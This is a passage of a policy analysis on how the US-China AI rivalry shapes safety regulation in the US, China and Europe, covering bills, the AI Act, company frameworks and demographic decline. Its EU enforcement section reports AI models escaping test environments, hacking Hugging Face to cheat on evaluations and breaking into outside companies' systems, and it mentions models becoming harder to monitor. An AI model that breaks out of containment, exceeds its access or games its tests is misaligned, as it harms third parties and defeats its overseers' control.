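Antitrust law is another obstacle, unrelated to China. American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claimed that the company heads' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce,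 a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government could therefore remove part of the obstacle without passing a safety law.

Trump offered companies a voluntary pact instead of binding rules. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Trump called it "morally binding", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary.

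A *New York Times* report that day gave a reason to doubt self-policing. According to Basu's summary, it found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could turn these promises into law but has not. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress in September as divided and inactive, and thought it was unlikely to pass major legislation before a serious incident.

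By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
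| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Makes companies get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei thought a dangerous swarm might become possible. The Act has one Republican backer. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and outlaw the most advanced AI.

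In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei again rejected a pause, partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The fear of China that Trump cites against new rules therefore also limits what Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, is willing to propose.

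### What China requires

Chinese companies have more legal duties than American ones before they release a model to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI of July 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must file details of its algorithms with the government and complete a security assessment. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 346 generative AI services. The Measures do not apply to models a company uses only for its own research, so a system that escaped control inside a laboratory could do harm before any of these checks applied.

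A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to run the tests. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of questions on a list of forbidden ones, and no more than 5 percent on a list of questions it should answer. The second limit prevents companies from passing by making a model refuse anything sensitive. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. They all concern what a model writes, and do not include the ability to hack a power grid or resist being switched off.

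Work on severe risks exists alongside these rules but has much less legal force.

| Chinese measure | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Forbidden political content, privacy, discrimination |
| Testing standard, 2024, and the national standard based on it, 2025 | Recommended, but regulators use it when registering services | The same |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Binding | AI content that people mistake for real |
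| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance | Many risks, including weapons knowledge and loss of control |
| Industry safety commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary | Safety teams, testing, security and research on frontier risks |

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made the industry commitments in 2024. Like the White House Accord, these commitments carry no legal penalties. A change to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 gives the state a general duty to strengthen its monitoring of AI risks, but sets no test for dangerous capabilities.

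Enforcement follows the same priorities. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included unregistered services, tools for faking faces and voices, and rumours. These are real harms, but the campaign offers little evidence of how Beijing would treat a popular model that could help someone make a weapon.

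Some Chinese companies take their own precautions against severe misuse. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement and the new model was still far better at hacking. Moonshot then published the weights, so skilled users can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

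It is harder to tell whether rivalry has weakened Chinese rules, because the government does not deliberate in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* relies mainly on official speeches and changes between drafts. The 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required every service to get permission in advance and all generated content to be true. The final version dropped both requirements, and Reuters called it "far less onerous" than the draft. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

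Rivalry could explain the change on licensing, but it isn't needed to explain the change to the rule on truth, which no company could have followed. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China had to master advanced chips and basic software, but he also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". China's ambassador to the United Nations had earlier accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. These statements show that Chinese leaders see AI as a contest with the United States, but unlike Trump's statements, they do not give that contest as a reason for dropping a safety rule.

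China also kept its political controls throughout, although they slow companies down and restrict their products. This suggests that fear of falling behind does not lead a government to drop every burdensome rule. A government under pressure from a rival seems to give up the rules it values least, and neither the United States nor China has yet treated protection against loss of control of AI as essential.

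### What company policies say about careless rivals

Some companies have also written safety rules for themselves that they can loosen if a competitor is less careful. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

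Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause training if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. The new version no longer commits Anthropic to pausing alone. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still expects to delay development if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

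These clauses resemble the strategy of a player in a trust dilemma who is careful as long as others are. They do not single out China, so a careless American company could trigger them just as easily. Both companies with these clauses have a reasonable argument that one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm if a dangerous model is already available to everyone. But every company can make the same argument about its own small addition to the danger. If several companies with such policies respond to one another, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. Public announcements and outside evaluators make this less likely, because a company then has to defend its claim that a rival was careless first.

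### Is rivalry the real cause?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow development, and if the extra speed makes the country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false. If every country acts on them, each ends up facing rivals and criminals who have dangerous AI.

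He argues that leads do not last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in 13 months. But a short lead can still persist. Chinese companies match each American model within months, and by then American companies have usually released a better one. His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that speed will bring permanent dominance than against the claim that a steady lead of a few months is worth having.

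Abiri's evidence on the cost of rules comes mostly from environmental regulation. He cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The comparison suits AI requirements such as incident reports and testing, but it is much weaker for pacing, because the purpose of pacing is to slow capabilities down.

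His claim about security is the strongest of the three when the danger comes from the developer's own models. An American company's speed does not protect Americans from a swarm that the company cannot control. Speed can still help against other dangers, for example if the leader uses its best model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get a similar one.

Rivalry with China was probably not the main cause of the American retreat. The Biden administration also feared Chinese AI, enough to restrict chip exports, but it introduced the reporting rule that Trump abolished. Trump opposes regulation in general. In January 2025 he ordered federal agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, including in industries where China is no threat. His officials also objected to Biden's AI policy as a form of censorship.

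Lobbying explains some of the weakening that rivalry does not. Companies asked for federal law to override state laws, and industry pressure helped cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30. Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

Lobbying is a weaker explanation for Trump's refusal to support a slowdown in September 2026, because the heads of four leading companies supported one. The most likely reasons are still that he feared losing the lead and did not believe in the danger, and his own words support both. Rivalry has probably mattered less as the original reason for deregulation than as an argument against restoring the rules.

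Rivalry can also produce more testing. The June 2026 order gives security agencies an early look at models that could attack American infrastructure, and the government would want this early look even more if it expected a foreign power to use similar models. Such testing is likely to concentrate on dangers that an enemy could exploit. A review designed to measure hacking ability focuses less on whether a model tends to deceive its own developers.

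Competition also sometimes rewards caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The evidence is anecdotal and Anthropic benefits from the story, but its commercial success at least shows that a company known for caution can do well.

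Moonshot is a more independent example. As a precaution, it gave up almost ten points on a hacking test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still became the best open-weight model in Raschka's ranking. Few paying customers want a model that can attack other people's computers, so Moonshot lost little by giving up that ability. Pacing would delay abilities that customers do pay for, and no company has yet shown that the market will reward such a delay.

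## How does Europe respond to the rivalry?

The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, that covers the severe risks of frontier models, including loss of control. American rules on these models are mostly voluntary, and China's compulsory tests are mainly for forbidden content. But companies outside Europe build most of the models the AI Act covers. European governments can try to build their own, set conditions for selling AI in Europe, or persuade Washington and Beijing to cooperate. They are trying all three at once, and these efforts conflict because Europe regulates American companies while depending on American chips.

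### Catching up

In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its AI Continent Action Plan. The plan expands a network of "AI factories", public supercomputing centres where researchers and small companies can use compute they could not afford to buy. It also proposes up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, for which the Commission wants to raise €20 billion.

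That is a large increase for Europe but would not close the gap. Cottier and Bye's estimates for Horinger imply that Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.2 million H100 chips. Five gigafactories full of H100s would have 500,000. With Nvidia's newer chips, which are two and a half times as powerful, all five would roughly match this one American data centre, and American companies keep building more. Public money cannot make up the difference while European private investment in AI stays so far below the American level.

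Europe would still depend on foreign technology even if it built more data centres. Nvidia would probably supply most of the chips, and European businesses that want the most capable models have to rent American ones or download Chinese ones. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip exports that would have applied to 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration withdrew the limits before they took effect. In a trade deal that August, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security rules with Washington's.

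Europe controls one essential part of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship them to China, largely at Washington's urging, so Europe has used its strongest leverage to protect the American lead. Europe would find it hard to use the same leverage against the United States, because the machines contain American parts.

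In the race models, danger comes from close rivals, so a distant third competitor like Europe has little effect. If Europe caught up, it could make the race more dangerous by adding another developer under pressure to hurry. Judging by its present plans, Europe seems to want to use AI widely and avoid depending on others, which is closer to China's declared aims than to a race for superintelligence.

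### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include all frontier models. A company that offers one in the EU has to document how it built and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

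The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction, and companies that sign it agree to decide in advance which risks they will not accept. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in another way.

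The Act requires careful development, but neither it nor the Code limits how fast capabilities may grow. A company can release a model without the Commission's approval.

### What the Commission has enforced

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit with these powers had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

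The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked developers of the riskiest models additional questions about safety. More than 30 companies received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

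The hardest cases involve AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers during tests in the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. A recent Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google model also entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

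On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

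According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to check claims about compute and test results.

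Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission has a stronger case if a model was already on sale in Europe. If courts read the exemption broadly, European law will have the same gap for laboratory accidents as China's Interim Measures.

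### What the omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "digital omnibus", a law that changes several others at once. The European Parliament and the member states adopted it in mid-2026. The table shows where the Act stood in early December 2026, based on the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author has since updated.

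| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Extra prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |

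The EU's omnibus delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but left the timetable for frontier models unchanged. It also simplified compliance for smaller organisations. It added prohibitions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*).

Officials gave competition as one of their reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that they spoke of "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness", themes of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy. French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin the day before the Commission published its proposal. Their governments called for a delay to the high-risk rules, and both leaders said Europe should not leave digital technology to the United States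 and China.

Some delay would have been hard to avoid even without foreign competition, because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

Officials loosened the rules that weigh on European hospitals, banks and manufacturers, not the rules on frontier models. If they had mainly feared falling behind at the frontier, they would probably have loosened the frontier rules. The changes seem to be more a response to European businesses, which had lobbied for a pause, than part of a race to build the most capable AI. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says Brussels has only gained time.

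### The Brussels effect

The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that the law lets Europe "play a leading role globally". It has reason to hope so, because companies have often applied EU rules worldwide without other governments requiring it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It happens when the EU market is too valuable to leave, the EU can enforce strict rules, and a separate version for Europe would cost more than one version for everyone. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide.

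Whether EU rules on AI spread abroad depends on what they require companies to change. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs the same whether the company sells it in one country or a hundred, and the results are useful everywhere. A company also can't train a model to be controllable only in Europe. Rules on testing, security and documentation should therefore spread easily. But a company can easily switch off a product feature for European users. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU versions of its Llama models that process images, and Apple delayed some AI features there. Both blamed EU rules other than the AI Act.

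Some evidence suggests that the EU's AI Act has influenced American rules. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code as complying with the state's requirements. The next month, California passed a safety law that, like the Act, requires developers to report serious incidents.

It is hard to tell how much of this the EU caused. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the Code, and its drafters borrowed from such frameworks. The EU therefore partly turned what careful companies already did into a legal duty. That duty still matters because a company can loosen its own policy when a rival is careless, as OpenAI's policy allows, but it cannot waive European law. The Brussels effect may do more to keep the most careful developers from lowering their standards than to raise those standards.

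The effect is probably weaker for Chinese developers. The Act also applies to open-weight models that companies offer in the EU, but a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. And a company that gives its models away loses little revenue if the EU bans them.

### American pressure

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance urged other governments to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, and Macron replied that AI needed rules to move forward. The United States and the United Kingdom then refused to sign the summit's declaration, as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported.

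The Trump administration later moved from criticism to threats. In August 2025 Trump said he would impose tariffs and restrict chip exports if countries kept digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from the United States over what it called censorship, and threatened to retaliate against European service companies, naming Mistral among others. Most of these complaints concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, but a limit on chip exports would damage Europe's AI plans even if the dispute was not about AI.

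The prisoner's dilemma offers one explanation for American resistance to European rules. Suppose Europe imposes a penalty of 2.5 points on A for racing but has no hold over B. A would get 2.5 instead of 5 by racing alone, and −1.5 instead of 1 if both raced, so it would do better to show restraint whatever B did. B would then race and get 5, leaving A with 0. Without the penalty, both would race and A would get 1, so A's government has a reason to fight the European rule. If the penalty applied to both, each would show restraint and get 3.

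European penalties fall more heavily on American companies than on Chinese developers of free models, because the American companies earn far more in Europe. The burden is small for now, since the EU's AI Act mainly requires testing and paperwork. American objections would be stronger if the EU began to recall frontier models or limit the speed of development.

The pressure may not have worked. The duties that fall most heavily on American AI companies took effect on schedule, and the Commission began using its new powers within a month.

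### Bringing the rivals together

The United States signed Europe's first binding agreement on AI under the Biden administration, but it has no obligations until it ratifies the agreement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires countries that join to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. The EU and the United Kingdom also signed and are likewise bound only once they ratify. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention exempts activities that protect national security, so it leaves out military AI, where the security dilemma is strongest.

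Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, deals more directly with frontier models. Its signatories promise to develop common methods for evaluating them, publish non-sensitive results, and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", where it is disputed how far the AI Act applies. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

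France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on the first day, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The text stayed open to other signatories (Prime Minister of Canada (2026), *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*). A Dutch government list from the next day adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone, but does not include Germany or the EU. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

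CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, and it requires developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". It mentions an urgent need for verification but creates no way to carry it out. Its most useful part may be the plan for sharing warnings, which can help even if the largest powers don't join.

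European governments have not united behind a single initiative. On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France launched its own appeal seven weeks later.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has chosen a forum that includes both rivals. The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four points, listed in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

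- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact would not limit the speed of development. That makes it easier for Trump to accept, but companies could still race as long as they disclosed the risks. Timing is another difficulty. The summit will take place in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). That is two months after the end of the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of AI agents.

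Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham calls Britain an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help with testing. Beijing may doubt Britain's impartiality, since Britain is a close American ally and shares intelligence with Washington.

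### Europe's influence on the two rivals

Europe has more influence over AI companies than over the American and Chinese governments. The threat of losing European customers can make a developer test its models and report accidents, but it doesn't reduce what either government expects to gain by leading in AI. Europe also can't promise either government that the other will hold back.

Europe probably has more influence through the information it can gather. The AI Office can demand safety records from any developer, American or Chinese, that offers a model in the EU, and Britain's institute can test models from both countries. If they found the same dangerous behaviour in both, each government would have evidence about its own companies that did not come from its rival. Such evidence could narrow their disagreement about the danger, which another declaration would not. But the AI Office would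 have to share what it learns, much of which is confidential, and Trump has already dismissed warnings from the heads of American AI companies.

For now the EU is also waiting for American politics to change. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, EU leaders renewed their push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, hoping that a weakened Trump would be easier to persuade. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress would offer a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time.

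## Does the prospect of social decline make governments hurry or take care?

European leaders delayed parts of the AI Act partly because they feared economic decline, and governments elsewhere have similar worries. Populations are ageing, public debts are growing, and some leaders expect a rival to overtake them. Governments that see AI as a cure have a reason to hurry. But AI could also cause decline if it put many people out of work, made politics less stable or gradually took important decisions out of human hands, and governments that expect this have a reason to take care. Researchers have written much less about these motives than about the race, so much of the argument rests on the history of wars and on evidence about older technologies.

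### Acting before it is too late

In *The Origins of Major War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is the strongest one, once its leaders expect it to weaken. A rising state has no reason to fight early, because its chances will improve, but a declining state may think it has to fight before its chances get worse. Copeland finds this pattern in Germany before both world wars, and argues that a declining power also brought on each of seven major wars before 1900. The danger grows if leaders think the decline will be deep and irreversible.

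Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points. One of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it now, but only 40 percent in five years. If that state fights now, it gets 60 points on average, minus its losses from the war. If it waits, the two will probably settle peacefully, but the settlement will reflect the new balance of power and leave it with about 40 points. It gains by fighting now if its losses would be less than 20 points. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* describes this as preferring an advantageous war today, despite the losses, to a disadvantageous peace tomorrow. The rival could promise to be generous later, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

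The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the declining state has a 60 percent chance of being first if it hurries and avoids disaster, and a 40 percent chance if it takes five years to develop AI safely. Being first is worth 100 points, and coming second or suffering a disaster is worth nothing. The state then does better by hurrying as long as the risk of disaster is below one third. If a disaster is instead worth minus 100 points, the limit falls to 12.5 percent. Without the decline, the state would have a 60 percent chance either way and no reason to accept any extra risk.

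Decline also makes it harder to agree on a pause. In a contest between two states, the rival gains whatever the declining state loses. The rival's chance of winning grows from 40 to 60 percent over the same five years, so it would welcome a five-year pause that the declining state would refuse.

Copeland's theory points to the United States, which leads in AI but could lose that lead. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, quote a US national commission on AI that called America's technological predominance "the backbone of its economic and military power" and said it was under threat. They warn that alarm about power shifting toward Asia could feed an arms race and discourage safety precautions, even if the shift itself is harmless.

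Brands and Beckley worry more about China. In *China Is a Declining Power* (2021) and their later book *Danger Zone*, they argue that the most dangerous states are "peaking powers", which grew much faster than the rest of the world and then slowed sharply. Germany in 1914 had the strongest army in Europe, but Russia was adding 470,000 men to its own. The German chief of staff wanted to fight "while we still stand a chance of victory". Japan's growth fell from 6.1 percent a year before 1920 to 1.8 percent in the 1920s. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan attacked while it had a temporary military advantage in the Pacific.

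Like the oil embargo on Japan, the American chip controls are meant to contain a rival but could also convince it that time is running out. So far, though, China has responded mainly by building up its own chip industry, an option Japan did not have with oil.

The theory of peaking powers has weaknesses. Brands and Beckley chose their cases to illustrate a pattern, and some fit it loosely, such as France's military interventions in Africa after the 1970s. Japan's economy stalled again in the 1990s without making the country aggressive. Analysts also disagree about whether China has peaked. Agee's *Peak China* (2025) describes economic stagnation and demographic decline, while the Freeman Spogli Institute's *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* disputes that China's rise is nearly over.

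The theory applies only if leaders believe their own country is declining, and neither government talks that way. Trump says the United States is well ahead, and Xi has said that the East is rising and the West is declining. But leaders have reasons to sound confident whatever they believe. Both governments could be pessimistic, Washington about how quickly Chinese models are improving and Beijing about China's birth rate. Still, there is little direct evidence that fear of decline, as distinct from the ordinary fear of being overtaken, has shaped AI policy in either country.

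### Ageing, slow growth and debt

All three powers are ageing. According to official statistics, about 16 percent of people in China, 18 percent in the United States and 22 percent in the EU are 65 or older. The news organisation Caixin reported in October 2026 that China's population had fallen by 3.39 million, its largest drop since 2022. *The Coming Pax Geriatrica* (Haas 2025) cites forecasts that the working-age population will shrink by 23 percent in China and about 17 percent in Europe between 2020 and 2050.

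China's economy is still growing faster than the others, officially by 5 percent in 2025, compared with about 2 percent in the United States and 1.5 percent in the EU. But official Chinese figures may be too high. Brands and Beckley cite studies that put true growth in 2019 closer to 2 percent than the official 6 percent. They also report that the combined debts of China's government, companies and households passed 300 percent of yearly output before the pandemic. The US federal government alone owes the public about as much as the country produces in a year.

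Pensions and health care will add to these debts. Haas expects China to spend about 20 percent of its output on both by 2050, up from 8 percent in 2020. Brands and Beckley, using a broader measure, expect 30 percent. The size of the burden is uncertain, but either level of spending would leave much less money for everything else.

In Europe, fear of decline has affected AI rules. In his 2024 report, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned that the EU's workforce would soon shrink by almost two million people a year. He also warned that the economy would barely grow before 2050 if productivity kept growing as slowly as it had since 2015. He called for up to €800 billion of extra investment a year and for faster adoption of AI across industry. In September 2025 he said the EU should pause the AI Act's next set of high-risk rules, and two months later the Commission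 proposed delaying them. Fear of decline was only one reason for the delay, which did not affect the rules on frontier models.

Companies in ageing countries install more industrial robots. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) found that ageing explained about 35 percent of the differences between countries in how many robots they installed between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the number of older workers relative to younger and middle-aged ones. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea. They estimate that the gap between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the two countries had aged in the same way. Past birth rates, which robots could not have influenced, predicted a very similar pattern.

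It is unclear whether this finding applies to AI. Robots mostly replace middle-aged people who do physical work in factories, and ageing makes these workers scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such effect for computers, which resemble today's AI models more closely than robots do. They also studied how widely companies use a technology, but a country can use AI widely without building frontier models or cutting back on safety tests.

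AI may not offset the economic effects of ageing either, so a government that counts on it to do so is taking a risk. Haas points to Japan, which gained little from the spread of information technology in the 1990s. Its productivity grew by only 1 percent between 1995 and 2005, a quarter of the growth in the decade before. Over the same period, the number of people in their forties, who are usually the most productive workers, fell by 29 percent relative to other age groups. Japan also had a banking crisis at the time, so ageing was probably not the only cause of the slowdown.

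Even if AI could relieve the labour shortage, ageing would be a weak reason to skip safety work. A 23 percent fall in the workforce over 30 years is slightly less than 1 percent a year, so a government that spent an extra year on testing would have a labour shortage for one more year, and it would get only a little worse in that time. A rival can take the lead in AI much faster than that. Ageing helps explain why a government wants AI, but not why it would want a model before testing is finished. Heavy debt could create more urgency, since lenders can lose confidence within weeks, but there is no clear case of a government loosening an AI safety rule because of debt.

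### Could ageing calm the rivalry?

Haas argues that ageing makes countries less likely to fight. Their economies grow more slowly, and pensions compete with weapons for public money. He reports that once a government spends more than a quarter of its budget on social welfare, it becomes significantly less likely to start a military dispute. Armies also run short of recruits. By 2050, East Asia will have 42 percent fewer people aged 18 to 23 than in 2020. Surveys in the United States and China find that older people are warier of using force.

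Statistics on recent wars fit this argument. Between 2012 and 2023, people aged 65 and over made up an average of 5 percent of the population in the countries that started violent conflicts, about half the world average. But young countries also tend to be poorer and have weaker governments, so the effect of age is hard to isolate. Russia is also an exception, since it invaded Ukraine despite having an old population.

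Haas concedes that a country that expects to grow weaker might use force while it still can. Like Haas, Brooks, Brooks and colleagues (2019) expect older societies to be more peaceful, but in *The Demographic Transition Theory of War* they also foresee security problems while Russia and China adjust. *The Graying of the Great Powers*, a study from the American think tank CSIS, concludes, contrary to Haas, that the same demographic trends bring growing threats.

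The argument that ageing makes countries more peaceful is weaker for AI than for war. An AI race needs few young recruits and causes no battlefield deaths to upset older voters. Private investors pay for most data centres in the United States, so spending on pensions hardly reduces the money available to build them. An army short of soldiers also has a reason to buy more AI. Haas doubts that machines can replace many soldiers, because holding territory takes people and drones need skilled crews. That would limit how much an army gained from AI, but generals might still try it.

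Ageing will also affect the two rivals unequally. In *A Geriatric Peace?*, Haas (2007) expected it to harm the United States much less than its potential competitors. If so, America's demographic position relative to China's will improve over time, even if its position in AI worsens, and an American president who counted on China's ageing could be patient.

### Decline that AI could cause

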